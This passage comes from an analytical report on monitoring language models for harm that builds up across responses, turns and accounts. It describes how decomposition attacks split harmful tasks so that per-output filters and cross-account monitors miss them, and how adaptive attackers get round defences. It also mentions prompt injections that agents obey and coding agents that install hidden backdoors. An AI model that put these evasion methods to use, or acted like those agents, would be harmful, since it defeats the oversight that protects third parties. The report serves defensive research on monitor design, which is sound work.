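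In the example of the profile built from public facts, a perfect guard would withhold the fifth fact, but the user would still have the first four. The operator's rubric would count this as a success, even though the user might find the missing fact in a few minutes with a search engine or by asking another model. *SentGuard* acknowledges the general problem that a system can't withdraw text it has already released.

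A larger buffer would have to reach back to the first fact. In the 6,000-word history of the librarian's town, the first fact appears at word 400 and the fifth at word 4,400. The 4,000 words between them are about 5,300 tokens, which take nearly two minutes to write at 50 tokens a second. Everyone who asked for a harmless town history would wait just as long. The formula for exposure leaves out this delay because it counts only text after the onset, and with cumulative harm the text before the onset is part of the harm.

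### How cloud services handle streamed text

According to documentation available in 2026, the streaming filters of three large suppliers let the developer choose whether users see text before or after it is checked.

| Service and setting | When the user gets the text | If the filter finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, default | After the check, in chunks | The service withholds the chunk and returns an error |
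| Azure OpenAI, asynchronous filter | At once | The stream stops, and the app has to hide what it has shown |
| Amazon Bedrock, default | After the check, in chunks | The user doesn't get the blocked text |
| Amazon Bedrock, asynchronous | At once | The service blocks later chunks |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, default | Before the check | The stream ends with an error, and the user keeps the text |
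| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, check first | After the check, in chunks | The user never gets the blocked chunk |

Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, its asynchronous filter is guaranteed to send a warning within about 1,000 characters of a violation. That is roughly 250 tokens, or five seconds of writing at 50 tokens a second. Microsoft recommends that apps redact the offending text when the warning arrives, but the user may already have read or copied it. The service also reports how far the filter has got while the response streams, so a developer could build a buffer in the app that hides text the filter hasn't checked yet.

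Even in the default setting, a request goes through unfiltered if the filter is down or can't finish in time, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The developer can tell only by checking the results for an error message. Microsoft has chosen to keep the service available when the filter fails, which suits most customers but would be a poor choice for an operator worried about weapons.

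Amazon's asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Masking replaces a detail such as a phone number with a placeholder, so the service has to hold the text back until it has found the detail. For agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* lists a default interval between checks of 50 characters, which is fewer than ten words.

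NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that developers run themselves. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default chunk size of 200 tokens. Each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so that a sentence on the boundary stays whole. For a 2,000-token response, ten checks read 2,450 tokens in total, far fewer than if each check reread the response from the start. But no check covers more than 250 tokens, or about 190 words. The librarian's facts are at least 800 words apart, so no check would include two of them.

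With the default setting, the exposure window can be a full chunk, plus whatever arrives while the check runs. With the stricter setting, a 200-token chunk takes four seconds to fill at 50 tokens a second, and the 300-token chunk that NVIDIA suggests for maximum safety takes six. The default is faster, which gives developers a reason to prefer it. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test of 20 requests to GPT-4o in which the first text arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. The test used the default setting, so the 0.55 seconds don't include any wait for a check.

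Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text when one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a response partway through. A developer can also have another Claude model take over automatically. If the response is streaming, the second model continues from the text already written, and the user keeps what they have received. If it isn't streaming, the service drops the partial text and the second model starts over.

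### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose a monitor flags 50 of every 100,000 exchanges, the share that Anthropic's final system flagged in its shadow deployment. The true share of harmful exchanges is unknown. If it is one in 100,000 and the monitor's recall is 90%, then

precision = recall × harmful exchanges / flagged exchanges = 0.9 × 1 / 50 = 1.8%.

At most 1.8% of flags would then be correct, and even perfect recall would raise that only to 2%. The monitor would interrupt about 55 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it caught. For half of the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in 110,000.

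The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of misuse. If ten exchanges in 100,000 were harmful, precision would be 18%. But attackers tend to try many times, so most harmful exchanges may come from a few accounts. An average over all traffic can therefore mislead, because a flag on an account with many earlier flags is much more likely to be correct.

SentGuard's average false-positive rate of 7.41% would be unworkable at these proportions, because it would interrupt about 7,400 of every 100,000 exchanges to catch at most one that was harmful. The rate on ordinary traffic would probably be much lower, since safety test sets contain many harmless answers to alarming questions, but it would have to be more than a hundred times lower than 7.41% to match 50 in 100,000.

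False alarms also add up over an agent's task, as they do over the sentences of a response. If each round independently has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a task of 500 rounds has a 22% chance of at least one. In practice, false alarms will cluster in tasks whose subject resembles something dangerous, so a few people will get nearly all of them.

### Who pays for a false alarm

Those few are likely to work in the fields the classifiers cover, such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* doesn't recommend Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 for professional biology research. The classifiers also read files, search results and anything else that reaches the model, so a document that someone else wrote can trigger an interruption.

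A false alarm costs more when it comes late. If a classifier stops a report after 30,000 tokens, Anthropic charges the developer for the prompt and all 30,000 tokens, and advises throwing the text away. Microsoft also charges for the tokens written before its filter stopped the response. Anthropic charges for some refusals that come before any output, to discourage people from probing its safeguards on a large scale. It limits this to categories where it has measured few false positives, so harmless users should rarely be charged.

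The user may lose the conversation as well as the text. According to Anthropic, the refusals continue until the developer deals with the turn that caused them. In a long project, that turn may contain the document that everything else depends on. Switching to another model is less disruptive, but in Anthropic's apps the conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may trigger the classifier again.

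False alarms hurt the operator less directly, through lost customers and the time of anyone who reviews the flags. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need more than four and a half hours to find one harmful exchange among 55 false alarms. Monitoring mostly benefits third parties who might otherwise have been victims of an attack. A virologist who loses an afternoon's work to a false alarm gets almost no benefit beyond what everyone else gets.

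A monitor can reduce this burden by using information about the account as well as the text. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" among the ways the company is trying to block fewer legitimate requests. Such signals could help with the security audit, which a monitor can't judge from the text alone. They would probably help established customers most and leave a student with a new account interrupted more often for asking the same question.

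## Harmful tasks split across turns and sessions

An account's history matters most when someone spreads a harmful task over many requests. In a decomposition attack, each request looks harmless and the attacker combines the answers. Pramod and colleagues count such a task as delivered once the messages' combined contents entail it. The harm is again cumulative, but its parts are in separate responses, and a monitor may never receive all of them together. Someone who wants to follow the librarian could ask about her choir in one conversation and about the river road in another.

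### What a monitor can see

What a monitor has to work with depends on where the requests are.

| Where the requests are | What a monitor could see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Every earlier request and answer, and activations that reflect them | Parts too far back for it to read or notice |
| Several sessions under one account | Each session, plus whatever the operator has stored about the account | Anything the operator has deleted or never linked |
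| Several accounts or models | Separate pieces with no reliable link between them | Everything sent to another company's model or to one the attacker runs |

Within one conversation, the model can also see the earlier turns, so it may refuse even if the monitor doesn't step in. In a new session, neither the model nor the monitor can see earlier requests unless the operator keeps a record. *Magnet* (2026) compares the success of split tasks delivered in one conversation with that of the same tasks delivered in separate sessions, and uses the difference to measure the effect of losing the earlier context. The results varied a lot between models and tasks, and for some models splitting barely helped the attacker.

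Agents tend to leave more evidence than question-and-answer sessions do. Pramod and colleagues point out that an agent working through a split task typically causes smaller harms, such as obtaining credentials, several requests before the one that completes the task. A monitor can react to those harms without having worked out the overall aim.

### Documented cases

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyber-espionage campaign against about thirty targets worldwide. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Software outside Claude divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, such as mapping a system or validating credentials. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, and banned the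 accounts involved. Its report doesn't specify how the attackers divided the work among identities, as *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) notes. The case is therefore good evidence that looking across sessions can expose a campaign, but weaker evidence that this works when nobody can link the accounts.

Other cases involved less planning. An OpenAI threat report from February 2025 describes people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities, asking for cover letters and answers to interview questions as honest applicants do. A person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues give this as an example of a decomposed task. The bomber may simply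 have asked one thing at a time, as most people do, but the monitor's problem is the same whether or not the split was deliberate.

### Why a filter on single answers can't rule this out

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter on individual outputs can guarantee safety against combinations. They describe a filter as a function f. If P is the set of texts that the operator permits, then

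f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x′ is a permitted replacement, such as a refusal. The argument against it has four premises:

1. A harmful text w consists of parts e₁ to eₙ and a structure S that determines how they fit together, so w = S(e₁, …, eₙ).
2. Each part has harmless uses, so the operator permits it.
3. The user can request each part in a separate context, where the filter has no access to the other parts or to S.
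4. The user knows S, or can find it out, and can combine the parts elsewhere.

If all four hold, the filter passes every part and the user ends up with w. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the filter is designed to ensure that each output is in P, and it has done so without mistakes.

An operator could reject the second premise and ban the parts, but taken far enough that would mean banning the alphabet, since every harmful text consists of letters. The same example weakens the fourth premise, because someone who can arrange letters into dangerous instructions must already know them. Glukhov and colleagues accept this and say that the practical risk has to be judged case by case. In the librarian's case S is trivial, because anyone can see how a workplace, a car and a route fit together. For a chemical weapon, S may be most of the difficulty. So the argument rules out a guarantee,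 but it doesn't show that split attacks usually work.

The same paper separately shows that if the user may know a code the filter doesn't, any permitted text could be a forbidden text in disguise. A consistent operator would then have to permit everything or nothing. A monitor that also reads the prompt may find the code there. But reading the prompt doesn't solve the problem of a harmful task split into permitted parts, because the other parts are in other conversations.

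Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat misuse as a computer security problem, where perfect protection is rare and people rely on controlling access and monitoring users. These measures can still make attacks slower, less reliable and more expensive. Splitting a task can already produce worse results than asking directly, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found when they tested it on questions that a strong model was willing to answer.

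### Limiting how much information leaks

Another reply is to limit what an attacker can learn in total. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this by how much an attacker's confidence in the right answer to a harmful question grows. With p as the attacker's probability for that answer before the exchange and p′ as the probability afterwards,

leakage = p′ × ln(p′ / p).

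An attacker whose confidence rises from 10% to 90% gains about 1.98. One whose confidence rises from 0.1% to 0.9% also becomes nine times as confident, but gains only 0.02, because 0.9% is still very low confidence.

The researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry. A small model acted as the attacker and questioned a larger one, while Llama Guard 3 checked both the questions and the answers. With a Mistral model as the attacker, the average leak in biology was 0.95 for split questions and 0.43 for a well-known jailbreak method. Llama Guard also flagged the split-question attacks less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. In chemistry, split questions again produced a larger leak, but with the Mistral attacker the difference could have been chance.

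To guarantee a limit on total leakage, an operator would cap the expected leakage of each answer at ε. If the answers are independent given what the attacker is trying to learn, k answers leak at most kε. If they aren't, the bound needs an additional term, because the answers may reveal more together than separately.

One way to meet the cap is to answer at random. The system gives a real answer with probability

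t = ε / (the largest expected leakage from one answer),

and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty response. Suppose one answer could leak as much as 2 and the operator wants 100 independent answers to leak no more than 1. Then ε is 0.01 and t is 0.005, so the system answers one question in 200. Harmless users who ask about the same subject get the same treatment, and the model's usefulness to them falls to 0.5% of what it was. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general bound. Under any mechanism with this kind of guarantee, harmless users can learn little if what they want to know is close to what an attacker wants to know.

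Hardly any operator of a general chatbot would accept the tradeoff this guarantee requires. The guarantee also depends on knowing k, and an attacker with ten accounts gets ten times as many answers, so the operator would still have to monitor users.

### Remembering what a user has asked

The main test of monitoring one user over time comes from Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues. They needed questions that safe models refuse and that unsafe but weaker models can't answer, since otherwise an attacker would have no reason to split them. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions passed their filters. GPT-5 correctly answered about 1% of the biology questions when asked directly. The best jailbreak raised this to 19%, and splitting the questions raised it to between 45% and 51%.

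The pieces of a split question look like ordinary biology questions to a detector that reads one prompt at a time. Unlike a jailbreak, a piece doesn't have to contain the harmful request in any form. The researchers found that, in the activations of a small Llama model, jailbreak prompts lay close to the questions that models refuse, while split questions lay mostly among the ones that models answer. The pieces looked more ordinary when a question was split into more of them.

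The researchers then tested whether detectors could separate pieces of refused questions from pieces of questions that models answer freely. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on this task, not much better than chance, and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

Their stateful monitor adds a memory for each user:

1. The retrained Llama Guard scores every prompt by itself.
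2. The monitor stores up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring prompts in a buffer.
3. When a new prompt arrives, a classifier reads the buffer, from the most suspicious prompt to the least, and labels the user harmful or benign.
4. If the label is "harmful", the service refuses the user's further requests.

The buffer keeps a prompt as long as few others score higher. A simpler monitor that read only the most recent prompts would drop an early warning sign once the user had asked enough other questions.

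| Classifier | AUC, one prompt at a time | AUC, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, retrained | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained much more, presumably because it is better at working out what a set of questions has in common.

These results are given as AUCs and precision-recall curves, not as recall at a fixed false-positive rate. As a rough estimate, if the scores of harmful and harmless users followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.86 would mean catching about 60% of harmful users at a 10% false-positive rate and about 21% at a 1% rate. The researchers also found that false alarms rose considerably with every classifier when harmful prompts were a small share of a user's prompts.

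The test is small and in some ways favours the defender. It uses 50 biology questions, and its users are random samples of prompts rather than real people. The guard that fills the buffer was trained on attacks written by the same model that wrote the test attacks. The test also assumes that each person keeps one account. Like a free-form summary, the buffer would probably drop the question about the yellow Citroën, at least from a history of 400 prompts.

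### Risk that rises during a conversation

Within a single conversation, a monitor can track how the model's internal state changes from turn to turn. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, April 2026) builds such a monitor for Qwen2.5-7B. Before each reply, the monitor reduces the model's activations at one layer to 69 numbers that reflect how close the model is to complying with a harmful request. A small network turns these numbers into a risk score, and a CUSUM adds up the scores over the turns.

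If the total is high but still below the alarm threshold, the monitor simulates the next three turns eight times with messages typical of attacks and eight times with harmless ones. It predicts only the 69 numbers, not the text. If the total climbs much further in the simulated attacks than in the harmless simulations, the monitor raises the alarm early. Without the harmless simulations for comparison, the false-positive rate rose from 7.9% to 25.6%.

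Yan and colleagues report a recall of 88.7% at a false-positive rate of 7.9% on the largest of three test sets, which has about 30,000 attack conversations averaging five turns. The alarm came an average of 1.11 turns before the model first complied. WildGuard, which judged each turn separately, had a recall of 72.6% and a false-positive rate of 22.4%. Results on the other two sets were similar.

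Adding up the evidence with a CUSUM made the monitor less likely to flag harmless conversations that contained one odd turn. Without the CUSUM, recall was higher, at 93.8%, and alarms came earlier, but the false-positive rate was 13.8%.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited another cumulative monitor and found that it caught 12.1% of successful attacks and flagged 15.1% of the conversations they counted as clean.

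Much of this gap probably comes from the scores. Yan and colleagues used a scorer that reads the model's activations, and they trained it on conversations from the same collections as the test. In the audit, a keyword scorer scored half of the conversations and a language model scored the other half. Each attack took four polite turns. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the scores didn't rise during an attack, so the CUSUM had nothing to add up. The monitor's original developers had reported a success rate of 93% on a benchmark where the individual steps looked more suspicious. They hadn't specified how to accumulate the evidence, so the auditors chose the CUSUM themselves.

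The two studies also count different things as false alarms. All 6,000 conversations in the audit appear to have been attacks, and the "clean" ones were those in which the model didn't give in. An operator might want an alarm on a failed attack, so the 15.1% is weak evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt harmless users, though a recall of 12.1% is poor either way. Yan and colleagues did use harmless conversations, on the same topics as the attacks. But GPT-4o wrote them, and the researchers replaced any in which a safety classifier flagged a turn, so real traffic would probably cause more false alarms.

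Neither result shows what would happen with cumulative harm. *SafeDream* counts an attack as successful at the first reply that at least two of three classifiers label harmful. Each classifier processes that reply without the rest of the conversation, so the test measures deferred harm. If six harmless answers together revealed how to follow the librarian, every turn would still be labeled safe in the training data.

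### When one attacker has many accounts

A memory for each user helps little if every part of the task comes from a different account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an attack of this kind for testing. A coordinating model gave narrow tasks to agents that had no information about the overall aim. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack split within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across separate conversations.

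Their defence looks for similar requests from different accounts. It scores how suspicious each request is, converts it to an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and assigns it to a cluster of related requests. When a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. About 99% of requests never need this step and are processed with almost no delay.

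The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One context at a time | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One context at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.5% |

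Looking across accounts helps modestly, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. Real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Six people with full knowledge of how the monitor worked spent two months attacking it. They found that different wording could spread one campaign over several clusters, so the final version checks a group of related clusters. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of the same prompt across accounts.

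This approach depends on attackers leaving such traces. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) examines what is possible when they don't. Suppose three new accounts each request a different piece of a program. They may belong to one attacker who will combine the pieces, or to three strangers. The service's records are identical in both cases, so any monitor that relies on them must act the same way in both. Reading the responses or the model's activations doesn't help distinguish the cases, because the model would produce the same ones for the same requests.

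The monitor can still block requests for a necessary piece, whoever makes them. If it can't tell attackers from other users and each attacker has one attempt, the lowest success rate it can hold attackers to is

1 − B / D, or zero if that is negative.

Here B is the average number of harmless requests that the monitor blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. Blocking a task's least requested piece stops the task while blocking the fewest harmless requests. Sun and colleagues collected 91 programming tasks that language models refuse, and 11,393 harmless requests for the 365 pieces those tasks need in total. D came to 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of the harmless requests. Halving the attacks' success rate would mean blocking about 8.8%.

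Such requests may be a small part of all traffic. If they make up 1%, blocking 17.5% of them affects fewer than one request in 500. But the people who need those particular pieces would be blocked repeatedly.

Monitoring works better if harmless users have established accounts and attackers use new ones, since the monitor can then concentrate on newcomers. This advantage disappears once attackers can try again and learn from what the service allows. In one experiment, an automated attacker that learned in this way succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never adapted. Sun and colleagues also tested ten defences, including a version of the clustering monitor. None stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

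The two studies are compatible. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested attacks whose pieces still resembled one another. Sun and colleagues removed that resemblance as a clue by matching every attack request with at least ten harmless requests for the same thing. Real attackers probably fall between these two cases, and careless ones are easier to catch.

To do better, a service needs information from outside the requests. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues mention stronger checks on payment or identity, like those banks carry out. They add that switching between accounts may itself look unusual enough to detect.

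### What it costs to remember users

No one can tell in advance which users' histories a monitor will need, so it has to store everyone's. For nearly all users, a buffer of their 30 most suspicious prompts would contain harmless but sensitive questions, such as ones about an overdose, a violent partner or a murder in a novel. Anyone who stole the buffer, or obtained it through a court, would learn far more about the user than from 30 random prompts. The monitor would in effect gather scattered facts about each user into a profile, as the six paragraphs do with the librarian.

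Attackers are rare, so most flags on users would be wrong, as with flags on single exchanges. On a service with a million users, including 100 attackers, a monitor with the estimated recall of 21% at a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 21 attackers and about 10,000 harmless users. Employees who reviewed the flags would read the private questions of thousands of harmless people. Monitoring across accounts intrudes further on privacy, because the model also processes strangers' requests when it evaluates one person's request.

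An operator can reduce the intrusion by deleting records after a few weeks, limiting them to a few subjects such as cyberattacks, or keeping a list of what the user has obtained instead of the user's words. Sun and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps such a list. Each measure has a drawback. A patient attacker can wait for the records to expire, and a reviewer who has only a list can't check whether the monitor misunderstood the original question.

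Keeping a limited history within each account seems justified for a few very serious harms. It needs fewer resources than any other form of monitoring over time, and Anthropic's response to the espionage campaign suggests that tracing and banning accounts works against some capable attackers. Identity checks for everyone are harder to justify because they would shut out people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a determined attacker could still take part of the task to another company's model.

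## Whether the alarm comes in time

Ordinary recall counts a harmful case as caught even if the alarm comes after the harm is done. A late alarm may still keep the rest of a written answer from reaching the user, but nobody can take back an email that an agent has already sent.

### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues score timing with a harm window. It opens at E, the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes at X, the tool call that carries out the attacker's overall goal. If the monitor first fires at message t, the alarm is timely when

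E ≤ t ≤ X.

Recall then splits into three shares of the harmful transcripts:

recall = early + timely + late.

The worked example is a decomposition attack on an invented company, with some unrelated harmless requests mixed in. The transcript has 72 messages, numbered from 0.

| Message | What the agent does | A first alarm here is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Announces a search for the company's employee portal | Early |
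| 14 | Drafts an email that tricks staff into sending their passwords | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending that email to staff | Timely (the window opens) |
| 51 | Logs in to the portal as an employee | Timely |
| 68 | Sends the stolen financial data to the attacker | Timely (the window closes) |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Late |

An alarm at message 1 would stop an agent that has only looked for a public web page. An alarm at message 25 would still come before any employee received the email, but one at message 71 would come too late to prevent anything. Message 14 is more debatable, but it counts as preparation under the labelling rules because an unsent draft does no harm.

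The score gives equal credit to an alarm anywhere inside the window, so an alarm can count as timely even if it comes after real damage. An alarm at message 67, for example, would save the financial data, but by then the agent has collected several employees' passwords and used them.

### What the benchmark found

The benchmark, from October 2026, has about 6,200 agent transcripts. Of these, 1,165 are multi-step tasks, half of them decomposition attacks, and another 582 repeat those attacks with harmless requests mixed in. In 2,828 more, the agent encounters a prompt injection, which it obeys in 1,881 cases. The remaining 1,644 transcripts end with the agent refusing. The language model Gemma 4 wrote most of the agent's messages and the fake tool results in the decomposition attacks.

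Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations: 14 prompted language models and three guard models. They allowed each to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The table shows results for four of the prompted monitors on decomposition attacks, with Gemma 4 as the monitoring model.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Recall | Timely, best threshold | Timely, threshold set beforehand |
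|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Whole conversation | The agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 26% |
| Quotes from the conversation | The agent's conduct | 93% | 50% | 36% |
| Whole conversation | The intent behind the tasks | 96% | 17% | 4% |

In the paper's main comparison, monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the attacks, but their first alarm fell inside the window on only 14% to 50%. With one prompt outside that comparison, the figure for alarms inside the window was 6%. Almost all of the shortfall comes from early alarms, since the first alarm was late on at most 3% of harmful transcripts.

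The last two columns differ because the researchers chose the threshold in two ways. For the headline figures, they used the threshold that gave the best timing on the evaluation transcripts, within the 10% limit. An operator can't do this, because it requires knowing in advance which transcripts are harmful and when they become so. The researchers also set thresholds from a separate tenth of the harmless transcripts and averaged the results over 500 random choices of that tenth. With these thresholds, the share of timely alarms was about 12 percentage points lower on average, while recall hardly changed.

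Reading the full history clearly helps a monitor catch more attacks than reading single messages, but its effect on timing is less clear. With the best threshold, the full history also seems to improve timing. With a threshold set beforehand, the Gemma monitor that read everything was timely less often than the one that read single messages, apparently because the extra context led it to raise the alarm too early. With Qwen3.6 as the monitor, a single test with a preset threshold slightly favoured the full history (40% timely against 36%), so the order isn't settled.

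Timing was much better on prompt injections. The monitor that rated the agent's current action with the full history in view was timely on 95% of them, and the one that read single messages was timely on 62%. The harm starts abruptly in these attacks, since everything before the injected instruction is harmless. The typical window is two messages long, compared with ten for decomposition attacks.

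A more capable monitor may not close this gap. Pramod and colleagues ran the action monitor on four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. The share of timely alarms rose from 26% to 94% on injections, but only from 47% to 52% on decomposition attacks, even with the best thresholds. Having the monitor reason at length before scoring didn't reliably improve detection either. With Qwen3.6, the monitor had to write 38 to 113 times as much text, and AUC fell slightly.

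### Judging the content or the action

A monitor that rates the intent behind a conversation does badly on prompt injections because the malicious instruction appears in every injection transcript, even the harmless ones where the agent ignores it. The Gemma intent monitor gave 63% of those harmless transcripts its maximum score, so any threshold low enough to flag anything would give a false-positive rate of at least 63%. A monitor that rates actions can tell whether the agent obeyed the instruction.

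The intent monitor's poor timing on decomposition attacks is partly due to the scoring rule. This monitor scores every message, including the user's, and it often fires on the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. The window for a timely alarm opens one message later, so this alarm doesn't count, though most operators would probably welcome it. Counting only the monitor's scores on the agent's messages raised its share of timely alarms from 17% to 41%, close to the action monitor's 43%.

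### When the agent was about to decline

Pramod and colleagues tested whether monitors respond to what the agent does or to how harmful the conversation sounds. They took 548 decomposition attacks, cut each at three points, and had Gemma write a refusal in place of the agent's next step. In the earliest version, the agent refuses at the point labelled as its first harmful commitment, so by those labels it never does anything harmful.

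On most of the models tested, monitors that rate actions flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts, far above the 10% limit set for flagging ordinary harmless ones. Almost all of these alarms came during the preparation, before the refusal. The intent monitor flagged 82% to 99% of the transcripts on the nine models that had a usable threshold, and it typically rated the refusal at 8 or 9 out of 10. A refusal that describes the requests as apparent fraud probably raises the intent rating.

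An alarm prevents no harm when the agent was going to decline anyway, and it takes up a reviewer's time. But the users in these transcripts were attempting an attack, and an operator who keeps a record for each account might want to know about a failed attempt, since the same person may try again. Counting these alarms as errors makes more sense for a monitor that interrupts people than for one that only keeps records.

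### Is an early alarm an error?

Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early alarms to see what triggered them. Eighteen were triggered by preparation, such as drafting the phishing email, searching for a target's credentials or profiling a private individual from public pages. Two were triggered by steps that were already harmful, so the label was a little late. Only one, triggered when the agent read its operator's own mailbox, had no basis.

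On this evidence, the researchers argue that the timing score understates how well monitors detect harm. Opening the window four messages sooner raised the share of timely alarms by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they compared. Their strict labelling rules also don't count reading public information as harm, so an alarm raised while an agent was collecting facts about the librarian would count as early, even though that is when it would help her most.

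The opposite view is that an early alarm is often a false alarm on a transcript that later turns bad. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) is a test built on this principle. It has 9,429 transcripts of coding agents. In some, the agent goes rogue at a known step, for example by installing a hidden way back into a system. Each of these is paired with a transcript in which an agent does the same task faithfully. An alarm is on time if it comes at the harmful step or within three steps after it, and earlier alarms get no credit. The table gives results for 216 transcripts that the researchers did not use during development.

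| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Detected cases with an on-time alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 pattern-matching rules | 86% | 78% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging each step in context | 95% | 6% | 89% |
| Cascade of the two | 76% | 44% | 40% |

The rules' timing was no better than chance, since firing at a random step would be on time in 24% of cases. On average they fired five steps before anything harmful happened, on ordinary code that matched a pattern. They also fired on 78% of the faithful transcripts, so the early alarms were not a sign of caution. The cascade did badly because the rules could flag a step without a check by the language model whenever their confidence was high.

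Comparing attacks with a control group of harmless transcripts makes the two views easier to reconcile. An early alarm is informative if the monitor rarely fires on harmless work that starts in the same way. The paired transcripts test this directly, and the rules fail that test. Pramod and colleagues' monitors do better, flagging most attacks early but at most about a tenth of harmless transcripts. However, their harmless transcripts are ordinary tasks, and only some open with nearly the same request as an attack, so they are a weaker test of whether a monitor could tell preparation for a phishing attack from a company's own phishing drill.

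The right time for an alarm also depends on what the alarm does. Passing the case to a stronger monitor at message 14 would be reasonable, but shutting the agent down at that point would be much less reasonable. Both benchmarks score only the first alarm, so a system that escalated at message 14 and stopped the agent at message 25 would get no credit for timing.

### How reliable the onset labels are

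A timing score is only as accurate as its labels. For the decomposition attacks, a language model, Claude Opus 5, chose every point at which a window opens. It read each transcript without being told the attacker's goal, and could choose only messages in which the agent announces an action and then takes it. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 attacks, and the timing results exclude those.

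To check the labels, the researchers had 40 transcripts rated again. A second run of the same model chose the same message in 37 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, chose the same message in 27, or 67.5%. With so few transcripts, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 80%. Most disagreements between the two companies' models were about whether an action was harmful at all, not where in the transcript it happened. More careful reading wouldn't settle these disagreements, because they concern the definition of harm.

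The labels also changed during the project. When Claude Opus 5 relabelled the 548 transcripts behind the refusal test, the onset moved in 294, typically to three messages later, and disappeared in 42. The refusal test still uses the old labels. Its main result probably holds, since a later onset would mean that the agent declined even further ahead of any harm. The timing scores are more sensitive to labelling errors. If four extra messages can add 14 to 27 points, errors of three messages could change the scores substantially.

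Felicia and colleagues had people with backgrounds in security engineering identify the harmful step. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But their task was easier, because a language model had inserted a violation at one step of an otherwise ordinary transcript.

### Does gradual harm have a single onset?

The harm window replaces one point with an interval, which suits an attack that does several harmful things on the way to a larger one but suits cumulative harm less well. If no part is harmful alone, there is no earlier harmful commitment, and the window opens only when the last necessary part appears. In the librarian's profile, the window opens at the fifth paragraph and also closes there, because the reader then has a usable profile. An alarm at the fourth paragraph is early, one at the sixth is late, and one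 at the fifth is timely only if the system withholds that paragraph.

In 423 of the benchmark's 1,059 labelled decomposition attacks, the first harmful commitment is also the commitment to the final goal. Separate timing scores for those 423 would come closer to measuring cumulative harm than the averages do.

An alternative is to drop the onset and score how much harm an alarm prevents. If H(t) is the share of the eventual harm already done by message t, an alarm at t prevents

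1 − H(t).

If an operator counts each of the librarian's six facts as a sixth of the harm, an alarm after the second paragraph prevents two thirds of it. Operators who score monitors this way have to decide how much each fact contributes, but they don't have to agree on where the harm begins. The score also needs a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a monitor that stopped every response at the first word would score best.

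### Delusion and dependence

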